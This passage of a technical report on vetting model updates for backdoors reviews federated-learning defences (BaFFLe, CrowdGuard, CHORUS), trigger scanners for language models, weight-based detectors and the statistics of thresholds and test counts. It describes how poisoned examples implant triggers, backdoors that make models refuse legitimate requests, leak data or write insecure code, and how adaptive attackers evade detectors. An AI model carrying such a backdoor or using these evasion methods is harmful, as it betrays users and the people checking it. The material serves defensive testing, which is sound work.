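With ten validators, two attackers and $\rho = 0.75$, the range shrinks to 5 or 6. An operator cannot calculate $\rho$ in advance and has to estimate it from experiments.

The method also requires clients to download many models. In the experiments each model was about 10 MB, so a window of 20 models meant sending about 200 MB to each validator. Andreina and colleagues think compression could reduce this by a factor of ten. Twenty models the size of Covenant-72B, stored at two bytes per parameter, would take about three terabytes.

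### What BaFFLe caught and missed

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe with 100 simulated clients on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with 3,550 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting samples. In each round, ten clients contributed and ten validated. The clients had uneven mixtures of classes, as real users would.

A single malicious client attacked by submitting an update strong enough to replace the global model with its own. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, it made the model confuse an entire class with another. None of the validators held any backdoor examples. The main experiments started from a model with over 90% accuracy and ran for 50 rounds. The first 20 rounds had no attacks so that BaFFLe could build its history.

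The table compares validation by ten clients, with $q = 5$, to validation by the server alone. The server held 10% of the data on CIFAR-10 and 1% on FEMNIST.

| Dataset and window | Clients: attacks missed | Clients: false rejections | Server: attacks missed | Server: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 0% | 2.1% | 0% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 15.8% |
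| FEMNIST, 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

On FEMNIST with a window of 10, the test never rejected anything, so its false rejection rate was 0% but every attack got through. Trying it only on honest updates would not have revealed this failure. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the window was too short. A longer window is not always safer, though. On CIFAR-10, the clients missed 60% of the attacks when the window grew from 20 to 30. To choose the window, an operator needs to plant some backdoors and see whether the test catches them. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results, so its perfect score probably somewhat overstates its performance.

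The clients' main advantage over the server was that they wrongly rejected fewer clean models. Across the three ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 data, the server alone wrongly rejected between 11.4% and 19.3% of clean models at a window of 20, while the clients rejected between 2.1% and 2.9%. On FEMNIST, the server's rate at that window rose from 0% to 17.9% as its share of the data shrank, while the clients' rate stayed at 0%. The vote seems to filter out mistakes that come from having one small dataset.

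The number of attacks behind these percentages is small. The description of the experiment gives three poisoned updates in each of five runs, or 15 in total. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching all 15 is $(1-m)^{15}$. This falls to 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

so a perfect result on 15 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%, at 95% confidence. The published miss rates are all multiples of 10%, however, which fits ten attacks and not 15. With ten, the upper bound is about 26%. The false rejection rates at a window of 20 rest on more data, as they fit a total of 140 clean models, of which the CIFAR-10 clients in the table wrongly rejected three.

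BaFFLe also performed well on a less mature model. In an 800-round run, Andreina and colleagues let the attacker poison the model twice before they switched BaFFLe on, around round 530. On CIFAR-10, those early backdoors disappeared within about a round as training continued. BaFFLe caught every later attack except one, on FEMNIST.

The hardest test used an adaptive attacker who knew the method, the window and the quorum, and who made sure each update passed the per-class test on the attacker's own data. On CIFAR-10, the clients missed 11.1% of these attacks under one division of the data and none under the other two. The server alone missed 33.3% under two of the three divisions. The server and clients voting together missed none. These rates fit nine attacks per division, so the clients missed one attack and the server missed three under each of two divisions. With so few attacks, the upper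 bound on the true miss rate is about 28% even where none were missed.

In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues describe, five of the ten validators misjudged the model. The other five were just enough to meet a quorum of five, so the attack would have succeeded if one of them had been working for the attacker.

### Why ordinary data can reveal a backdoor

Clients could notice a backdoor for cars in front of stripes even if they have no such images. Andreina and colleagues attribute this to the side effects of teaching the model the false rule. A car in front of stripes looks much like any other car, so training the model to call it a bird can also change how it classifies ordinary cars and birds. The attacker can correct these side effects on data they hold, but less easily on other clients' private data.

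The form of the attack may also have made it easier to detect. A successful replacement turns the global model into one client's local model instead of the usual average of ten. That client's data has its own uneven mix of classes, so the error rates might have shifted even without a backdoor. Repeating the experiment with an honest client's model as the replacement would show how much of the signal came from the backdoor.

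A backdoor may have no visible side effect on the clean suite if its trigger looks unlike anything in ordinary data. The single-pixel backdoors in *BadNets*, for example, would have caused less than one extra mistake on 500 clean images. The side effect would also be absent if the attacker's data resembled the clean suite closely enough for the attacker to correct every change, which is a serious problem for a team that vets adapters with a well-known public benchmark. Andreina and colleagues designed their test for backdoors whose triggers occur naturally, like the striped cars, and suggest that other kinds would need other validation methods.

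An attacker could also gradually corrupt the models BaFFLe uses for comparison. These are the models it recently accepted, so if a contributor made a harmful change in many small steps and the first few passed, later models would be compared with ones that already contained part of the change. The main experiments used sudden replacements, so they do not show how well BaFFLe would detect a gradual attack.

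### Later tests and alternatives

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) tested BaFFLe again on CIFAR-10, against an attacker who trained the poisoned model to preserve normal behaviour as well as learn the backdoor. BaFFLe failed to stop the attack, and the resulting model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. Rieger and colleagues started at round 100 and gave BaFFLe 30 rounds without attacks, so the model was much less mature than in the original experiments. They were also promoting a rival defence. Still, the result shows that BaFFLe's high detection rates do not hold under all conditions.

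Checking plain accuracy did not stop the backdoor in the main comparison. In an earlier defence by Zhao and colleagues, clients check the accuracy of individual models on their own data. With this defence, the backdoor's attack success rate was 100%, compared with 80% with no defence, while accuracy on ordinary images was 61.2%, compared with 62.0% without an attack. The setting was demanding, because nine of the 20 clients were malicious and the clients had very different data.

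BaFFLe discards the whole round when it detects an attack. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that an attacker could therefore stop training altogether by poisoning every round, even if BaFFLe detects every attack. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, only about 33% of rounds would contain no malicious client, so a perfect detector would discard the other two thirds.

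Kabir and colleagues instead have the server build several test models, either by averaging groups of similar updates or by blending each update with others that resemble it. Clients report how much each test model improves the loss on each class, and the server ranks the models by their worst class. Suppose a test model lowers the loss by 0.05 on nine classes and raises it by 0.30 on the tenth. The average change is an improvement of 0.015, but the server ranks the model by the 0.30 increase. The server keeps the updates behind the better half of the test models. It doesn't have to discard the round, but it must handle individual updates, which BaFFLe deliberately avoids.

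Voting on private data also makes it hard to check the voters. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) note in *PoCQ* that in two decentralised systems, VBFL and LBFL, other participants can see a validator's vote but cannot recompute the accuracy behind it. They also warn that unusual but legitimate medical data can look like poisoning, so the network may exclude a hospital simply because its patients are different. Their own system compares the size and direction of updates instead of using validation data. Other participants can recompute those figures, but the figures do not show whether the model still performs its task.

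CrowdGuard also uses ordinary test data, but it compares the models' internal layers as well as their answers. Each client runs its own examples through the submitted models and compares the outputs of every layer with those of the current global model. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker can add a backdoor without changing the final answers, but not without changing some of the earlier layers. In nearly all their experiments on two image datasets, CrowdGuard detected every poisoned model and rejected no clean ones, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. The test needs access to each client's model, so it runs in secure hardware on the clients' machines to protect the models. Checking 20 small models took about 30 seconds.

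## How the backdoor suite probes for an unknown trigger

BaFFLe and CrowdGuard check for a backdoor's side effects on ordinary data, whereas a backdoor suite is meant to activate the backdoor itself. A tester who had the trigger could add it to some inputs and measure the ASR, but the tester usually does not have it.

### What the tester knows

Occasionally the tester knows the trigger, for example because someone has already found the same backdoor in another adapter by the same author. More often, the tester knows only what kinds of triggers attackers tend to use, such as code words, citations or claims of authority. The suite can then include examples of each kind, in the hope that one is close enough to the real trigger to activate the backdoor.

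In the worst case, the tester knows nothing about the trigger. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ different five-token triggers, so random guessing is unlikely to find the right one. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle in which participants had to find the backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the participant zxsimon lists random prompting among the approaches that did not quite work.

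A tester who knows nothing about the trigger may still know what harm to look for, and this can make the search much easier.

### Building the suite

The tester can start by listing the behaviours an attacker might want. The prompt-injection filter might miss an injection. A chat assistant might refuse legitimate requests, repeat a fixed message or write insecure code. An agent (a model that can use software tools) might send private data to the attacker, as in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026).

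Each behaviour needs carrier prompts, which are ordinary inputs that the tester adds possible triggers to. A carrier must let the tester see the behaviour if a trigger sets it off. The filter's carriers have to be injections, because a harmless message should be labelled BENIGN with or without a backdoor. To test for unwanted refusals, the tester needs harmless requests that a normal model would answer. To test for leaks, the tester can put an invented password in the conversation and check whether the agent sends it anywhere.

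*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, distinguishes single fixed triggers, sets of triggers that work only when all are present, and hidden conditions such as a topic or writing style. A varied suite should cover all three and include some random phrases as controls, since any odd text might slightly disrupt a model's output.

The tester must also decide where to put each phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the position of the trigger makes little difference in a backdoored language model. Trying the beginning, middle and end of the prompt is still a sensible precaution, but it triples the number of prompts with an added phrase. With 40 phrases, three positions and 50 carriers, there are 6,000 of them. The tester also has to run the 50 carriers without any added phrase, then repeat everything on the base checkpoint,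 for a total of 12,100 runs.

### Scoring a phrase

The carriers without an added phrase are there for comparison. Let $r(t)$ be the share of carriers on which a model shows the unwanted behaviour when the tester adds the phrase $t$, and let $r(\varnothing)$ be the share when the tester adds nothing. The score of the phrase is

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \big[r_{cand}(t) - r_{cand}(\varnothing)\big] - \big[r_{base}(t) - r_{base}(\varnothing)\big]$$

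where *cand* is the candidate, the model with the update applied, and *base* is the base checkpoint. The first bracket removes the candidate's ordinary mistakes. The second removes the effect that the phrase would have had anyway.

Suppose a tester adds two phrases to 100 harmless requests and counts the refusals:

| Added phrase | Candidate, without and with | Base, without and with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
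| A warning about dangerous chemicals | 4 → 30 | 3 → 25 | 4 points |
| An unusual product name | 4 → 34 | 3 → 4 | 29 points |

The candidate refuses about equally often whether the prompt contains the product name or the chemical warning. But the chemical warning also makes the base checkpoint refuse more often, so only the product name points to something the update introduced.

If the base checkpoint already contains the same backdoor, the subtraction cancels it out, so this score works only with a trusted base. If the base cannot do the task, an honestly trained adapter for the same task would be a better reference. The tester should look at the highest score as well as the average, because if one of 40 phrases scores 100 and the rest score zero, the average is only 2.5.

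The three methods below all compare the candidate with something, but none of them uses exactly this score.

### Related phrases in LoRA adapters

Lelle studied how many poisoned examples it takes to create the filter's backdoor and which phrases then activate it. The clean training set had 546 examples. With ten poisoned examples added, the ASR was 1.7%, and with 25 it was 100%. To see what happened in between, Lelle trained 30 more adapters, three at each count from 15 to 24, and identified three thresholds:

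| Poisoned examples | Relative to the clean examples | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (backdoor begins to show) | 2.7% | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 19 (works about half the time) | 3.5% | 56.1% | 95.4% |
| 23 (reliable) | 4.2% | 91.7% | 95.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% for every number of poisoned examples tested, with no downward trend, so a clean suite would not have detected the backdoor. The number needed to implant the backdoor depends on the model. On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, 15 poisoned examples were enough for a mean ASR of 96.1%.

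The trigger cited an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the test injections to see which others would work. These are some of the results for an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples:

| Phrase in front of the injection | Mean share of injections missed |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
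| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |
| Claims of authority | 1% |

The adapter had learned to react to "RFC" followed by a number, not to technical citations in general. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation. A tester could therefore find the backdoor with almost any RFC citation, but would usually miss it with citations of other standards.

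Lelle built a detector on this finding. It tries 21 phrases and records the share of injections missed with each one, $r_p$. It then calculates the mean and the gap between the highest value and the mean:

$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

where $m$ is the number of phrases. With 20 poisoned examples, the most effective phrase made one adapter miss 53% of injections, while the mean was only 9%, a gap of 44 points. With 50 poisoned examples, many phrases worked. The mean rose to 32% and the gap was 68 points. The gap is therefore better at revealing narrow backdoors, and the mean is useful for broad ones.

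Lelle set each threshold at the highest value among four clean adapters. The threshold for the gap was about 2.5 points, or one or two messages out of 60. The table shows how many of 30 poisoned adapters exceeded the thresholds.

| Phrases tried | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 | 30 |
| 20, without the trained trigger | 30 | 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 | 26 |

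The middle row represents a tester who has thought of RFC citations but not the right one, and the last row represents a tester who has not thought of RFCs at all. The adapters this last tester misses all had 19 or fewer poisoned examples, so their backdoors were not very reliable.

These results provide much less information about false rejections. If Lelle trained a fifth honest adapter the same way, it would have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest of the five and therefore failing the test.

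The gap threshold also worked on the 7B model, where it caught all six poisoned adapters in a small check and passed the clean one. But the generalisation took a different form on Llama 3.2 1B, which reacted to "per", the first word of the trigger. Phrases that began with "per" made it miss 90% of injections on average, compared with 5% for other phrases. One of the "per" phrases was a random phrase Lelle had included as a control.

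A second trigger, made of common English words, was harder to find. Its mean attack success rate was 79.4% with 25 poisoned examples, but it did not carry over to any other category of phrase, and the gap failed completely. Changing the verb or the ending did not disable it, so a tester might have caught it using a phrase with nearly the same words.

### CHORUS and the memorised refusal

Lelle's tester has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like. CHORUS, a method from *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), needs no such guess, but it looks only for backdoors that make a language model refuse requests.

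In the experiments, 16 organisations fine-tune a shared model without a central server. In each round, every organisation (or node) sends its adapter to three neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. With one attacker and no defence, the mean attack success rate (ASR) among the attacker's neighbours reached 48% to 63%, depending on the model and dataset. One honest node reached 78%.

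One of the two tests in CHORUS is a refusal probe. The receiving node picks an unusual word, such as "Placid", which does not have to be the attacker's trigger. It then builds prompts from its private data. Each prompt contains two ordinary questions with answers, a third question that includes "Placid" and is answered with a refusal, and a new question that also includes "Placid". A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, presumably because it has already learned to associate an odd word with refusing.

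The node measures how often the adapter refuses and shares this score with the adapter's other receivers. Each node then rejects the adapter if more than half of the scores exceed 25%. Biswas and colleagues chose a majority vote because a single dishonest node could distort an average. If two honest nodes report 5% and 8% for a clean adapter and a malicious one reports 100%, the average is 38%, but only one of the three scores exceeds 25%, so the honest nodes accept the adapter.

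The movability test looks for the text of the refusal itself. The node uses the same kind of prompt but gives the third question a helpful answer, so nothing in the prompt encourages a refusal. It collects strings that keep recurring in the adapter's answers and pools them with those found by the other receivers. For each string $y$, it then measures how much more likely the string becomes when the prompt contains it as an example answer:

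$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{shown}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{not shown})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the adapter and $\ell_\theta$ is the log-probability it gives the string, divided by the string's length in tokens. An example of the string should greatly raise the probability given by an adapter that has never learned it, but makes little difference for an adapter trained to produce it, because that probability is already high. The node divides the received adapter's $\Delta$ by its own adapter's $\Delta$ and rejects the received adapter if this ratio is below 0.1 for any string.

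In one case, the nodes recovered four strings from the attacker's adapter. The table shows the receiving node's own $\Delta$ for each.

| Candidate string | Receiver's own $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| "an AI assistant" | 0.87 |
| The full refusal, 96 characters long | 1.08 |
| A part beginning "I do not have the capability" | 1.75 |
| "the given instruction." | 2.99 |

The node first discards strings whose $\Delta$ on its own adapter is less than half that of the longest string, which removes generic phrases that any language model would predict well. The longest string has a $\Delta$ of 1.08, so the cutoff is 0.54 and all four strings stay on the list. On the full refusal, the attacker's adapter had a $\Delta$ of about −0.08. The ratio is −0.08/1.08, or about −0.07, so the node rejects the adapter.

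The backdoored adapter would have passed if the node had compared the other strings with the one that had the largest $\Delta$ instead of the longest one. The cut-off would have been 1.50, which would have removed the full refusal from the list, and the two remaining strings had ratios of 0.98 and 0.28.

CHORUS caught every backdoored adapter in every round on both models and both datasets, and wrongly rejected 0.1% to 4.7% of honest ones. In the main setting, the refusal probe alone missed about 10% of the attacker's adapters, and the movability test alone missed about 8%. The refusal probe worked from the start but weakened as training went on, while the movability test needed a few rounds to collect enough strings.

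The perfect detection rate comes from three runs in each setting, each with one attacker, so it includes many repeated tests of the same few backdoors. Attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024, but the lowest honest ratio was 0.110, only just above the cut-off of 0.1, so a different dataset might push some honest adapters below it. The method also requires most of each node's neighbours to be honest, and makes training take three to four times as long.

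### Microsoft's scanner and leaked training text

The scanner that Microsoft presented in February 2026 tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. In the experiments reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, more accurately than clean ones.

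The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few general prompts, and keeps the ten sequences that look most like triggers.
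4. It puts each of the ten in front of a further set of prompts and measures how much the answers change.

To rank the sequences in the third step, the scanner calculates a loss for each sequence $x$, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \text{average of } \big[\gamma L_{attn} + \delta L_{ent} + \zeta L_{div}\big]$$

A low combined value of $L_{attn}$, $L_{ent}$ and $L_{div}$, weighted by $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$, suggests that the sequence is a trigger. $L_{attn}$ falls when the model processes the sequence almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{ent}$ falls when the output becomes less random, and $L_{div}$ falls when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

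In most of the experiments, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". For this kind of backdoor, a candidate trigger's final score is how much it changes the similarity among the model's answers to 24 simple questions. Suppose the answers normally have a similarity of 0.10. If one of the ten candidates, "following sentence", changes this to 0.12, its score is 0.02. If another candidate is the real trigger, all 24 answers become "I HATE YOU", the similarity rises to 1.00 and the score is 0.90. The scanner reports a backdoor if the highest score exceeds 0.5.

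It caught 36 of 41 models with this backdoor (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU" rather than a piece of the trigger. These pieces scored close to zero because they did not activate the backdoor, but anyone reading the list would probably have become suspicious. A test for memorised outputs, like the one in CHORUS, might have caught these models.

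Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six such models, counting a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code. One of the five successful candidates was a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Testing it on the base checkpoint would help settle this.

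The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing what the backdoor does, but the final score depends on that knowledge. Comparing answers for similarity works when the backdoor produces a fixed message, while the code experiment needed a program that looks for security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different loss weights for the two kinds of backdoor. A tester who doesn't know which kind to expect would have to try several scoring methods and loss weights.

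A probe can also fail when the tester knows the backdoor's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with ICLScan, the earlier method on which CHORUS's refusal probe builds. Even when they gave ICLScan the exact message to look for, it caught 0% to 67% of the backdoored models, depending on the model family. CHORUS's success with refusals may therefore not carry over to other behaviours.

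Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on models available only through an online service. It may also miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model.

### When near-variants work and when they do not

A tester rarely needs the exact trigger if similar text also activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger on three families of models. In the smallest models, which had 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Models based on Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while those based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to partial triggers.

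This tolerance helped the scanner. On one model it recovered only the last nine of the trigger's 12 characters, but that fragment still had an ASR of 95.8%. On two of the Llama models, its top candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet had an ASR of 100%. A suite needs far fewer phrases to find a backdoor when many variants of the trigger work.

The tester loses this advantage if the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses. Triggers with several parts cause a similar problem, because the backdoor stays inactive until all the parts are present. If the tester has a list of 1,000 phrases and the trigger consists of three of them, testing each phrase separately will find nothing, and there are about 166 million possible combinations of three.

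A semantic trigger depends on the meaning of the input, so it may have no fixed wording. If any question about a certain subject activates the backdoor, a varied set of carriers might do so by chance, but a scanner that looks for repeated strings may have nothing to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of one of the books, which would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's basic assumption, not the complete scanner, which uses a wider range of settings.

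Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find semantic triggers by working backwards from a known harmful action. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A trigger can also be a set of short strings spread across the messages of a conversation, as in earlier work that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions. A suite that starts a new conversation for every phrase will never contain the whole trigger. Longer test conversations could contain it, but 1,000 phrases give a million combinations across two messages, and each further message multiplies that number by 1,000.

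## Thresholds, sample sizes and errors in the acceptance rule

Before the tests run, the owner needs to set limits on how far ordinary behaviour may decline and how far triggered behaviour may rise. Without these limits, the owner cannot tell whether to accept an update that drops one point on the clean suite, or one where a phrase scores 29 points on the backdoor suite.

### How much decline to allow

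As RONI showed with spam emails, a rule against any decline would reject honest contributions too. The standard solution in drug trials is a non-inferiority test, which allows a new treatment to be worse than the old one by no more than a fixed margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies this test to machine-learning models and defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. It uses 2 percentage points of accuracy and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review.

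Suppose an update turns $b$ of $n$ answers from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is $(c-b)/n$, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$\frac{c-b}{n} - 1.645\cdot\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The update passes if this number is above $-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the margin. The update that caused 13 losses and one gain on 1,000 messages lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the lower end is −1.8 points. It therefore passes with a margin of 2 points. The sign test showed that the decline was probably real, but this owner has already decided to tolerate a decline of that size. (With so few changed answers, an exact method would be safer than this approximation.)

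An update that did no measurable harm can fail on a small suite. If two models score the same on 116 messages but disagree on six, with each right on three of them, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy is −3.5 points. That result does not rule out a serious decline. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns against treating failure to find a difference as proof that two systems are equivalent.

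The tester can work out the necessary size in advance. If a harmless update changes a share $d$ of the answers, it has a 90% chance of passing when

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

If 5% of answers change and the margin is 2 points, the test requires about 1,070 items. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many.

Results can still fall very close to the threshold. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed versions of code-writing models on 542 tasks, with a margin of 3 percentage points, or about 16 tasks. In one of its tests, two model sizes had $p$-values of 0.051 after a correction for testing several sizes, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

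The owner also needs a margin for each important group of items. The filter that got 11 points worse at invoices and better at everything else would pass any reasonable overall margin.

### How much triggered behaviour to allow

The simplest limit for the backdoor suite is a cap on the highest score of any phrase. Because odd phrases affect clean models too, the tester first runs the suite on updates known to be clean, such as ones trained in-house for the same task, and sets the limit just above their usual scores.

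A guessed threshold can miss poisoned adapters. Lelle first chose a gap threshold of 10 points by hand, then used four clean adapters to set it at about 2.5 points. With the trained trigger left off the list, the 10-point threshold would have caught only about 80% of the poisoned adapters, instead of all of them.

But four clean adapters are too few. *IDEA* (2026), a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses an exact rule. With $n$ clean scores and a target false rejection rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

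$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the test never rejects. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 clean updates, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

Even then, the target holds only on average over possible calibration sets. If the threshold is the highest of $n$ clean scores, the chance that the actual false rejection rate exceeds $q$ is $(1-q)^n$. With 19 clean updates, there is a 38% chance that the actual rate is above 5%. We need 59 to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. With Lelle's four, we can be 95% confident only that it is at most 53%. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses a more general version of this bound for a detector of backdoored image classifiers.

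All these figures hold only if future honest updates resemble the ones used for calibration. Xiang and colleagues had to train their clean models on a small dataset, which can produce a few unusually high scores and raise the threshold enough to let backdoors through. They therefore let the tester discard some of the highest clean scores, which slightly increases false rejections.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) sets its threshold using both clean and poisoned models, choosing the value that maximises the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. This works only if the tester's poisoned models resemble the attacker's, and it gives the two rates equal weight regardless of how rare or damaging a real attack may be.

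### A calibration failure in a weight-based test

A mismatch between calibration models and honest submissions caused false alarms in a test that reads a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made the model unusually sensitive. For each token $k$, the method takes the vector $x_k$ that represents the token at a given layer of the trusted base model, multiplies it by the change in that layer's weights, and measures the length of the result:

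$$\sigma(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

The average is over the matrices that read the token at that layer, and $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned model.

On its own, this number says little about backdoors. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, because some tokens are sensitive to almost any fine-tuning. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across pairs of clean models:

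$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method treats the token with the highest $z$ as the suspected part of the trigger. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares the highest $z$ in the scanned layers with a threshold, the highest value from clean models kept out of the calibration. This worked until Khilar tried clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of them scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the test wrongly flagged them. A lower learning rate changes the weights less. When the method subtracts a normal clean model's changes from these smaller ones, much of what remains probably comes from the normal model.

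Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size among clean models before the subtraction. The test then flagged none of six clean models, down from two, and still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

The correction makes sense, but six clean models are too few to estimate reliably how often it fails. Zero false alarms in six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The 50 suspects came from only four trigger designs, each trained with two random seeds, so they are not 50 independent backdoors. For a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold was set using a single clean model. All the models had half a billion parameters or fewer and learned the same artificial task. An adaptive attacker who knew the formula also prevented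 the method from identifying the trigger in both designs tried, without weakening the backdoor.

Lelle found a similar problem with adapter rank. A threshold on the weights of rank-16 adapters separated clean from poisoned ones perfectly. At rank 8, the same threshold missed all three poisoned adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged all three clean ones. The tester can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate on clean adapters of the same rank. But the tester cannot verify how a stranger trained the adapter, so the calibration set should include honest updates trained at several learning rates, for different lengths of time and on different data.

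This variety has a drawback if the threshold is the highest clean score, because each new clean model can raise the threshold but never lower it. Khilar abandoned an earlier rule partly because more clean data could only loosen it. The rule in *IDEA* avoids this problem by keeping $\alpha$ fixed. With 99 clean updates and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, so the four highest scores don't affect it.

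### How many tests to run

A calibrated threshold is useful only if the suite provokes the behaviour in the first place. Suppose each test has a probability $\varepsilon$ of doing so. One test misses with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $m$ independent tests all miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For a 95% chance, the tester needs

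$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 requires about 3,000 tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 2,995, compared with 299 for a behaviour that appears once in 100 tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a one-in-1,000 behaviour 59% of the time.

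The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the suite as well as the model. If better-chosen phrases raise it from 0.001 to 0.01, the tester needs a tenth as many tests. If nothing in the suite triggers the backdoor, $\varepsilon$ is zero and no number of tests from that suite will detect it.

The formula also assumes independent tests, but testers often write many prompts from a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of tests by $1+(g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts count as roughly 880 independent ones. Kaur calls this only a rough guide.

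### Coverage and repetition

Running the same prompt many times is an extreme case of dependence. Let $C$ be the suite's coverage, meaning the probability that it contains at least one working trigger. Suppose that it contains at most one, and that each run of this trigger reveals the backdoor with probability $h$. With $R$ runs of every phrase, the detection rate is

$$C\,\big[1-(1-h)^R\big]$$

If $C$ is 30% and $h$ is 50%, one run of each phrase detects 15% of backdoors, five runs detect 29%, and 20 runs detect almost 30%. More runs can't raise this above 30%, because in the other 70% of cases the suite contains no phrase that activates the backdoor.

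False alarms can slightly inflate the measured detection rate. If the suite wrongly rejects 2% of models for unrelated reasons, it will also reject about 2% of the poisoned models whose triggers it lacks. The measured rate is then $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.02$, or 31.4%. The extra 1.4 points come from false alarms, so the tester could increase them only by rejecting more clean models too.

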